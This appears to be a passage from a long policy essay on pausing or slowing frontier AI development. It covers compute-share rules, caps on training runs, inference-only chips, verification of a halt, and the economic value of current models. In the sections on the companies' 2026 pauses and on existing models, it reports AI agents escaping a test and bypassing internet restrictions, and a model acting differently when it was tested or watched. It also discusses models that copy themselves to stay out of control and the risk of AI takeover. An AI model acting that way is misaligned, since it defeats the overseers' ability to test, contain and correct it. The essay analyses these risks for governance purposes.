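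Proposals also differ over when a restriction should begin. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI companies, would begin one when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer pauses some of its work, its rivals pause related work, and researchers analyse the danger before anyone resumes. Fist and colleagues would wait until automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Customers might get more out of today's models under that plan than without it. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. He expects testing before release to be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves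 itself to be harder still.

### A temporary pause

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes four tentative options that the US government could adopt on its own: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a cap on risk. The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the more demanding ones, but would choose between the compute shares and the ban.

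In a pause, companies would have to stop improving their most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use their compute only for inference for outside customers and to keep any spare chips idle, so that none could be used for frontier training. Their engineers could still make existing models run more efficiently, so customers might get faster or cheaper answers.

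Read literally, this rule would also forbid compute-heavy safety research and maintenance training, which updates a model's knowledge or repairs faults without aiming to raise its general capability. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research but thinks inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from work on capabilities, so it treats the pause as a stopgap. Going without updates for a few months would do customers little harm, since models already go on sale with knowledge several months out of date, but going without them for several years would matter more.

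Customers might also suffer from weaker competition. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-supported Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he predicts that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market during an industry-wide freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves or close. That could happen if every company had to stop where it was. If a rule bound only the leading companies, others could catch up, and customers would have more choice.

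WKAR also reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The consumers allege that the deal will slow improvements to subscriptions they pay for. Because their complaint is about expected improvements, they could win without having lost any of the service they signed up for.

### Minimum shares of compute

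*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and build stronger models, so they can give more to one only by taking from another or getting more chips. The second way to slow development is to restrict how companies divide their compute. For example, they would have to use at least 70% of it for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for building stronger models.

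Imagine a company with 100 units of compute, divided as follows. The starting figures are invented.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 40 | 70 | +75% |
| Safety research | 5 | 25 | +400% |
| Capability research | 55 | 5 | −91% |

Supply to customers rises by 75%. If customers kept spending the same total, the price per token would fall by about 43%. But if demand stayed at 40 units, the company could still comply by switching off chips until only about 57 units of compute were in use, since 40 is about 70% of 57. Customers would notice no change, and nearly half the company's chips would sit idle. The government could prevent this by counting idle chips in the total, and the company would then have to cut its prices until the extra supply sold.

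Capability research would slow by less than the 91% cut suggests. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also yield some insights into capability, worth as much as another 5% of compute. ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times the compute of the last, so companies that give up a large share of their compute fall behind by less than one might expect. If each step took twice as much compute as the one before, a company with an eleventh of its former research compute would be three or four steps behind where it would have been.

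The effect would also shrink as compute grew. If the company's total grew 2.6-fold a year, as computing capacity recently did, the 5% for capability research would be back at 55 units in about two and a half years. The 75% increase for customers would equal about seven months of ordinary growth. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep tightening the rule. The AI Futures Project wants the government to test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares based on the results.

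How much the rule would change depends on how companies divide their compute now, and they publish little about this. The best public clue is an Epoch AI analysis titled "Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments", cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If large companies still follow that pattern, the invented company is close to reality. But the use of AI agents has grown quickly since 2024, and a company that already used 65% of its compute to serve customers would have to increase that amount by only 8%.

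Auditors with extensive access to a company would check that its inference was for outside customers. Otherwise, a company might pay another firm to generate training data for it, and this could be counted as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers type, which would also give users some privacy.

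To enforce the share of compute reserved for safety, auditors would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company would then have little reason to use this compute to improve its models, because it would be funding work that its rivals could also use. But a company that must publish its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to its actual models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, which is small enough that little damage would result even if companies misused all of it.

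### Older models for AI research

In the third option, a company could keep all its compute for research, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research. In late November 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers could have used Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February, but not Fable 5.2. If frontier models kept improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the models helping researchers would be ten or eleven points behind the newest ones.

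Customers could use the new model from the day of its release, months before the developer's own researchers could work with it. Companies now use their models internally first. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

How much the rule slowed development would depend on how much AI was speeding it up. If AI does little to accelerate research, banning the newest models would barely slow it. If each model helps to build a much better one within weeks, a nine-month wait would prevent that rapid improvement. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to object to this rule than to a pause. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares while AI is relatively weak and slower progress once AI is stronger.

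Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. This could be difficult, because much AI research is ordinary software engineering. If the rule applied to outside firms as well, customers who build AI tools themselves would have to go back to older models.

### A cap on risk

Compute shares and the age of models are only rough measures of danger. The fourth option would limit danger directly. The government would ask several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, to estimate how likely a company was to cause an irreversible catastrophe over the coming months. It would then average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

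The AI Futures Project illustrates how to choose that limit. In its example, companies going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control along the way. The limit could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would be roughly a 1% risk of AI taking control per company per month.

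The figure fits a period of 18 months, in which three companies with a 1% monthly risk each would produce a total risk of 42%. But the cap is meant to lengthen that period. Over 30 months, the same monthly risk would produce a total of 60%, and the assessors would have to lower the cap to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Even then the risk would be extremely high. The AI Futures Project itself contrasts its 1% with the US limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

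Under a cap, a company could keep improving its models as long as it had good evidence that they were safe. It might have to use safer methods that were ten times less efficient, and customers would probably pay some of the extra cost. It might also have to stop using a model it had caught misbehaving. If it was already selling that model, people could lose a service they relied on, so a cap could disrupt users more than the compute shares would.

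The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run cap to the other options, because fixed compute shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, and the time would be more valuable later. But the cap would depend on estimates of existential risk, which nobody can check against past cases. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Both kinds of manipulation would be much harder with a count of chips.

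The group is divided over whether to slow development aggressively today. Its members agree that governments should do so by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. They expect companies to reach that point between 2027 and 2030. They also agree on trying moderate measures now, so that officials and auditors get some practice.

### A limit on the size of training runs

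Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a much longer halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett is one of them. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they would postpone it for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the compute in each training run:

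- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would ban training.

A model with 10 billion weights would reach the upper limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens, using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token. Many existing models are well above that limit.

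| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of a new run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Banned |

The limits would apply to new training, so people could keep using all four. They could also update them to some extent. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of recent text takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the lower limit if officials count only the new computation and not the computation used to train the original model.

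Better methods would let developers build stronger models with the same compute, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would exempt AI built for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

The coalition would also require anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A ministry could stay under the limit and keep an open-weight model on a few of its own machines as a fallback. A hospital network that needed 50 chips would have to accept inspectors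 or move its model elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful future AI, end the American lead and hurt the industry and financial markets. They also say that existing services can continue only if development stops soon enough. If developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can do much of the work of building its successor, governments will have to control inference as well. People who rely on today's services might therefore lose less from an early halt than from a late one.

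### A slower race that continues

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China that slows AI development without stopping it. The two countries ban uncontrolled self-accelerating AI research. Developers publish how they train their models, but data centres that serve customers can keep their work private. AI matches top experts in the mid-2030s, and the countries then hold it at that level before superintelligence arrives around 2040.

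Users would see a long series of better models. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, so hardly anyone would still practise the work AI had taken over. The plan's slower pace would give people time to make AI safe, but it would not keep their dependence on AI low unless they also used that time to prepare fallbacks.

During a long slowdown, countries would keep building data centres. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch all this new capacity to training and advance much faster than before. To prevent this, the scenario lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement, for example with a remote kill switch. That might discourage cheating, but it would be dangerous for users. If computing capacity had grown tenfold since the agreement, nine-tenths of it could disappear at once, including chips running hospital systems.

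Keeping existing services running under an agreement also requires preparation. In the scenario, engineers modify data centres so that they can run models but not train them. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, countries that didn't trust each other might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. Customers would then lose much of their service, even though nobody intended to restrict inference.

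### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed a "hardwired pause". For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The United States and China would both have to agree, and each would want proof that the other was complying.

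At first, existing chips would keep serving customers while inspectors checked that nobody used them for training. Owners would phase them out once enough inference-only chips were available. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday would still let scientists use training chips for declared, open research in internationally supervised "scientific preserves". Maintenance training could perhaps happen there too.

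To train a model, a chip must calculate how each weight should change and store the new value. An inference-only chip restricts some of these operations. In the strictest design, the manufacturer builds the weights of one approved model into the circuits, where nobody can change them. Looser designs would load weights from outside but accept only models that had passed safety tests.

A pause in development might make existing services cheaper for customers. A chip built for a single model can be simpler and faster than a general one, but *Exstill* (2026) points out that it becomes obsolete as soon as the model changes. Companies have therefore had little reason to build such chips for frontier models, which they replace every few months. A ten-year pause would remove that objection. The savings would be limited, though, because building the weights into the chip avoids fetching them from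 memory, but the chip still has to move the intermediate results it calculates for each conversation, according to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026).

Built-in weights would also make faults expensive to fix. If auditors found that a medical model missed a certain kind of tumour, its developer could not send out a correction, and the hospital would have to replace the chips. *Exstill* describes a compromise in which the chip has the model's structure built in but loads the weights, so it can run a new version with the same structure. This would allow repairs, but it would also allow a more capable model with the same structure, unless the chip rejected unapproved weights. With that restriction, a hospital that retrained an open-weight model for its own patients would need permission to run the retrained model.

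In the English version of their article, published in Mint, the three researchers warn that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. This risk is larger in a ten-year halt on new models than in a short pause, because customers could not count on a newcomer to offer something better. Customers might therefore need rules on prices and access, though they could still choose between existing models if governments approved several.

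### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried small pauses. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI had found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Customers kept the models they already had. The Los Angeles Times reported on 14 September that OpenAI had resumed training.

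Even with the extra time, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez says that the model detected that it was being tested about half the time, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It did not withdraw any model from customers as part of this pause.

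OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News reports described this as a pause in training. If it had also applied to paying customers, they would have lost agents that browse the web or run code. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The company promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Its release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that the pause had at least partly ended, although it could have done much of that model's training before September.

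The clearest effect on OpenAI's customers was therefore a delay in getting a new model. The summer pauses lasted only weeks, and a leading model has typically held first place for about seven weeks, so even customers who always wanted the best model had little time in which to miss out. They could also switch to a competitor's newer model, which would not be possible if every company stopped.

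## Whether a halt could be enforced and sustained

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the public had little evidence of them beyond the companies' own statements. A halt of several years would need better evidence. Rival governments would want proof that nobody was training a stronger model, and that proof would have to stay reliable as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Verification also matters to users, because a government that can't tell training from inference may restrict both.

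### Finding the chips and watching them

To enforce a halt, governments would have to steer new chips into monitored data centres, prevent forbidden training at those sites, and find chips that people already own. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for doing this and expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. Inspectors could record every chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Governments could also stop production at any factory that refused to cooperate. Barnett thinks a simpler way of making chips is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes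 have taken decades to mature.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings for only 15%, but it looked only for large sites. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Governments could do better than Epoch AI by making owners declare their chips and comparing the declarations with manufacturers' sales records.

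Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres by their cooling equipment. They work well for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and deliberate concealment makes even large ones harder to find.

How much this matters depends on the limit on training compute. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about six months to match the estimated training compute of GPT-5, but only about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites alone would miss sites that could exceed a low limit, so enforcing one depends on good records of who owns the chips.

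Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors can count them, check that nobody has moved or altered them, and question the staff. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, including these five.

| Tool | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Available now |
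| Electricity monitoring | That a large computing site is running, but not what it is running | Available now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Available now if the operator cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large job | Near term |
| Tamper-proof counters in chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research |

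The workload classifiers reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tried them on operators who want to fool them. Even honest operators would trigger many false alarms. If one job in 100 were training, and the classifiers were right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the classifiers to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

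Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chip companies might take 18 months to four years to develop built-in counters, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. Researchers are also working on equipment that doesn't require new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors can later check it against what the operator claims to have run.

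AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments needn't wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and computing logs but not change anything. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. The inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that start training runs on their own. The article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

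But counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, whereas inspecting an AI company could expose the code its rivals want. According to the article, spies can steal these secrets anyway. That is probably true of some secrets, but a company would still rather lose a few than hand over all of them. Inspectors in known companies would also miss a secret project elsewhere, so this plan still depends on tracking chips.

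A halt in one country needs less verification than an international one. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by the government, should be enough, because an American company is much less able than a foreign state to tamper with hardware undetected.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers find ways to train better models with less compute. Suppose a dangerous model would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and governments ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban works until the compute required has fallen 500-fold. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, that takes ln 500 / ln *g* years.

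| Yearly fall in required compute | Time until the ban no longer covers the model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years |

Governments could lower the limit on the size of training runs as methods improved. But smaller training runs fit in smaller buildings, where inspectors are least likely to find them, and more people could afford the chips. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Barnett suggests lowering the size at which a site needs monitoring, which would make enforcement more intrusive for everyone else.

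All three rates in the table come from serious estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, including one by Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, got either 16-fold or about 60-fold from the same data, depending on the averaging method. It gives an overall guess of 20-fold.

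The estimates vary so widely partly because the data are poor. Companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so each estimate relies on a few models. The MIRI analysis found that the compute required for one level of capability was falling 30,000-fold a year. For the next level up, it found a twofold fall, based on two models released five weeks apart. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models may look efficient because developers tuned them to the tests. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for what the post was measuring. The best-known threefold estimate covers only initial training, and only up to 2023, so it leaves out the later training on graded tasks.

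The estimates also measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability from the rise in capability at a fixed level of compute. The MIRI figure measures how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. This is easier than surpassing every existing model, because developers know it can be done and can train on the stronger model's answers. Such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

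If nobody has yet built the dangerous model, the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast a halt would weaken. The 60-fold rate becomes more relevant once somebody has built the model and others can use it.

A halt might slow algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. Two improvements whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If most progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever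 larger scale, a cap on the size of training runs would hold back much of it.

However, they extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better training data. A cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research as well to make a halt last more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors examine the training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods or forbidden kinds of data. Anyone who invented a better method in secret would risk discovery by using it in a large monitored data centre, but inspectors would miss a method that was also used in secret. Barnett would add interviews with researchers,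 since few people can advance the frontier and a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. Neither approach would work well once AI could do the research itself.

### Dangerous models that already exist

A limit on training protects people only from models that nobody has trained yet. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could do much to help build a model that would, or could do either after modification. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it.

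Eliminating existing models is much harder than controlling training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company could delete its copies, but it couldn't prove to a rival government that none survived. Barnett thinks governments might never regain control of a model that could copy itself to new machines and keep itself running.

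Governments would then have to monitor small groups of chips too. Inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as weapons design or AI research, or they could allow chips to run only approved models. Either approach would affect ordinary users. For example, a ministry that kept an open-weight model on a few machines as a fallback could lose its privacy or need permission to run the model. If the halt began before anyone had trained a dangerous model, the ministry could keep using its model as before.

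A ban on training would not help if an otherwise safe model became dangerous when allowed to reason for longer. Barnett suggests that such long reasoning might take so much compute that only large, already monitored data centres could do it.

Barnett's plan assumes that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. That is a strong assumption, because he counts any model that can substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous, and companies are trying hard to build such models.

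### Whether to start early or wait

The difficulty of a halt therefore depends on when it starts, and nobody knows exactly when that difficulty will rise sharply. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A government that waits for proof of danger may get it from a model whose deletion no one can verify. The AI Futures Project adds that a government might plan to act at a certain milestone and then change its mind, or might still be debating whether AI has reached that milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one.

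But there are good reasons to delay a halt. The AI Futures Project thinks an early slowdown would mostly lengthen the period before AI can automate software engineering, rather than the riskier period that follows. It could also use up some of the American lead over China. And if better methods weaken a ban within a few years, a halt that begins long before the danger may be failing by the time it is needed, and people would have gone without better models in the meantime.

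Much of the case for waiting depends on governments recognising the right moment, which Barnett gives strong reasons to doubt. But if dangerous models are still a decade away, an immediate halt could waste several years of progress. Chip records and monitoring equipment take years to set up and are useful whenever a halt begins, so even a government that prefers to wait should start on them now.

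One of Barnett's preparations conflicts with the advice to keep a model on one's own machines. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to monitor. A hospital that rented chips would be easier to inspect, but the cloud company could cut it off. Governments could exempt small, registered backup systems, but they would then have more sites to track.

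### If the United States stopped and China did not

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. This is because much of Chinese companies' progress comes from training on American models' answers and adopting American methods, and a halt would leave them without new models or methods to learn from. The figure is the group's judgement, so it could easily be wrong by several months.

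On this estimate, the United States could stop by itself for up to a year without falling behind, and use the time to protect its companies against theft. At present a foreign state could probably steal a new model soon after an American company built it, so racing ahead would probably gain the United States less than it seems. Building tamper-proof counters into chips or training a new generation of radiologists would take much longer than a year, and any halt beyond a year would need China's agreement.

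Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts that such an agreement could last. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that a freeze would collapse as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating, and that China would hardly want to stop while American companies were ahead. He notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the United States restricting chip exports. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever the other does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

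The Huawei example shows that export controls can be evaded. It is weaker evidence against an agreement with inspections, because China had never agreed to go without those chips. Amir's objection about the American lead is harder to answer. A freeze would preserve that lead, so China might demand time to catch up first, or a share in the benefits of American models. AI Frontiers replies that both countries would suffer from mass unemployment, terrorism or out-of-control AI agents, wherever the AI came from. Amir's preferred rules seem worth having, but they would not slow development.

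Suspicion is less destructive if the two countries deal with each other repeatedly. As an illustration, suppose each country gets 3 for a month in which both hold back and 1 for a month in which both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they interact for only one month, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies.

Now suppose the months continue indefinitely, each country values next month at 90% of this one, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 5 a month until it is caught and 1 a month afterwards. With these numbers, cheating pays only if it stays hidden for at least seven months, so imperfect inspections can be enough if they uncover cheating sooner than that.

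This reasoning fails if a few months of secret work could give one country a permanent advantage, because the other could no longer punish it. Countries that expect AI to improve itself rapidly may believe this. Cooperation is therefore probably easier while a cheat would still need a long time to reach a decisive capability. The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to companies. If they all trusted the same risk assessments, they could slow down step by step, each responding to the others, but a single defector could restart the race.

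### What happens when a halt ends

Even a halt that everyone obeyed could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If data centres kept growing and researchers kept finding better methods during the halt, developers would build up a large stock of unused compute and knowledge, known as an overhang. Suppose computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. After a three-year halt, developers would have about 18 times the compute and could use it 27 times as efficiently, so their next models could be equivalent to ones trained with about 475 times as much compute as before. Without a halt, they would have reached the same point in the same three years, but in steps, with time to notice problems.

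*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for technologies that leapt forward after a pause and found none. A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects more directly that a pause would also reduce investment in chips, research and training staff, so developers would have less to draw on when it ended. A commenter on that essay disagreed, imagining three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much computing.

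Which of them is right depends largely on what the halt allows. If companies may keep selling inference, they have a reason to keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expected more than 10 in 2027. Some investors would withdraw if no better models were coming, but strong sales of existing ones could pay for much of the expansion. A halt that preserved today's services could therefore lead to a larger overhang than one that damaged the industry.

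AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that unused compute does no harm while a limit is stable and nobody can evade it. The danger comes from the limit ending suddenly. Governments could avoid that by raising the limit gradually and testing the new models at each step. Users would lose little under this approach, but it wouldn't help if the agreement collapsed.

Governments would have to keep the stock of training chips small to guard against a collapse. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, which could leave users without enough computing power for inference. Inference-only chips would avoid that shortage if manufacturers could make them secure enough. The AI Futures Project's plan to let each country destroy the other's new data centres would remove the overhang most completely, but it would also end any services running there.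 The group considers the overhang less important for a halt in one country, which would probably be too short for much of one to build up.

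## How much value today's models hold if they never improve

If AI progress stopped but today's models stayed in use, people would keep the benefits they already get from AI. They could also get more out of the same models, because most of the work that AI could help with is still done without it. Suppose 10 of a law firm's 100 lawyers use a model to review contracts. If the other 90 could each save as much time by using it, the same model could save the firm ten times as much time as it does now.

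Some commentators think most of the economy is in this position. A column in Semafor claims that even if frontier development stopped today, current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. A column in The National describes an "enormous backlog" of valuable uses that companies could work through during a pause. Neither column estimates how much value this would add, but economists have a simple way to do so.

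### Tasks, adoption and savings

The usual estimate multiplies the share of work that AI can help with, the share of that work people use it for, and the percentage it cuts from the cost of that work. If AI could help with 20% of an economy's work, people used it for half of that, and it cut the cost by 10%, the economy could make the same things for 1% less. The method relies on Hulten's theorem that a small saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's share of spending.

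The value of today's models is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, usually rises by more because firms respond to the gain by buying more equipment. Published estimates use both measures, so they can seem to differ more than they do.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known early estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that within ten years firms would be using AI profitably for about 4.6% of tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over the decade. GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. MIT Sloan contrasts this with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would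 add 7% to global GDP in ten years.

Acemoglu had to use studies of much older models, so his 0.66% estimate is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could yield. His method is still useful. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025), for example, applies it with newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

### An estimate for the models of late 2025

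In late 2025, Anthropic applied the same method to 100,000 conversations with its own model, Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The average saving was about 80%. The researchers weighted each task by the wages US employers pay for it, and assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. They concluded that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for ten years, roughly doubling its recent rate.

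Anthropic assumed that the models would not improve, which makes its estimate unusually relevant to a halt. But it also assumed that the whole US economy would adopt AI within the decade. The 1.8 points are therefore what those models might yield if everyone used them, and Anthropic did not present them as a forecast.

Anthropic was measuring its own product and relied on Claude's time estimates. In a check on 1,000 real software tasks, those estimates matched the actual times almost as well as the developers' own forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50). But the check covered only one field, and Claude's estimates couldn't include the time people spent correcting its work after a conversation ended. Randomised trials of AI tools have mostly found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI made people slower.

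Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) addressed two of the objections in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude itself. Claude succeeded about two-thirds of the time in chat conversations, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2. For businesses that call Claude from their own software, the estimate fell to 1.0.

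The second objection is that bottlenecks limit the gains. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, so she can't teach many more pupils. When Appel and colleagues allowed for this as well, the estimates fell to 0.8 points a year for chat and 0.6 for business software. Even 0.6 points a year would add up to about 6% over a decade.

These corrections still start from an uncertain figure. Appel and colleagues used a new sample of a million conversations, in which many tasks appeared only a handful of times. They excluded tasks with fewer than 200 appearances, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced the original 1.8 points. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given an estimate of about 5 points a year, so the larger sample doesn't confirm the earlier result.

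### How much of the gain people already have

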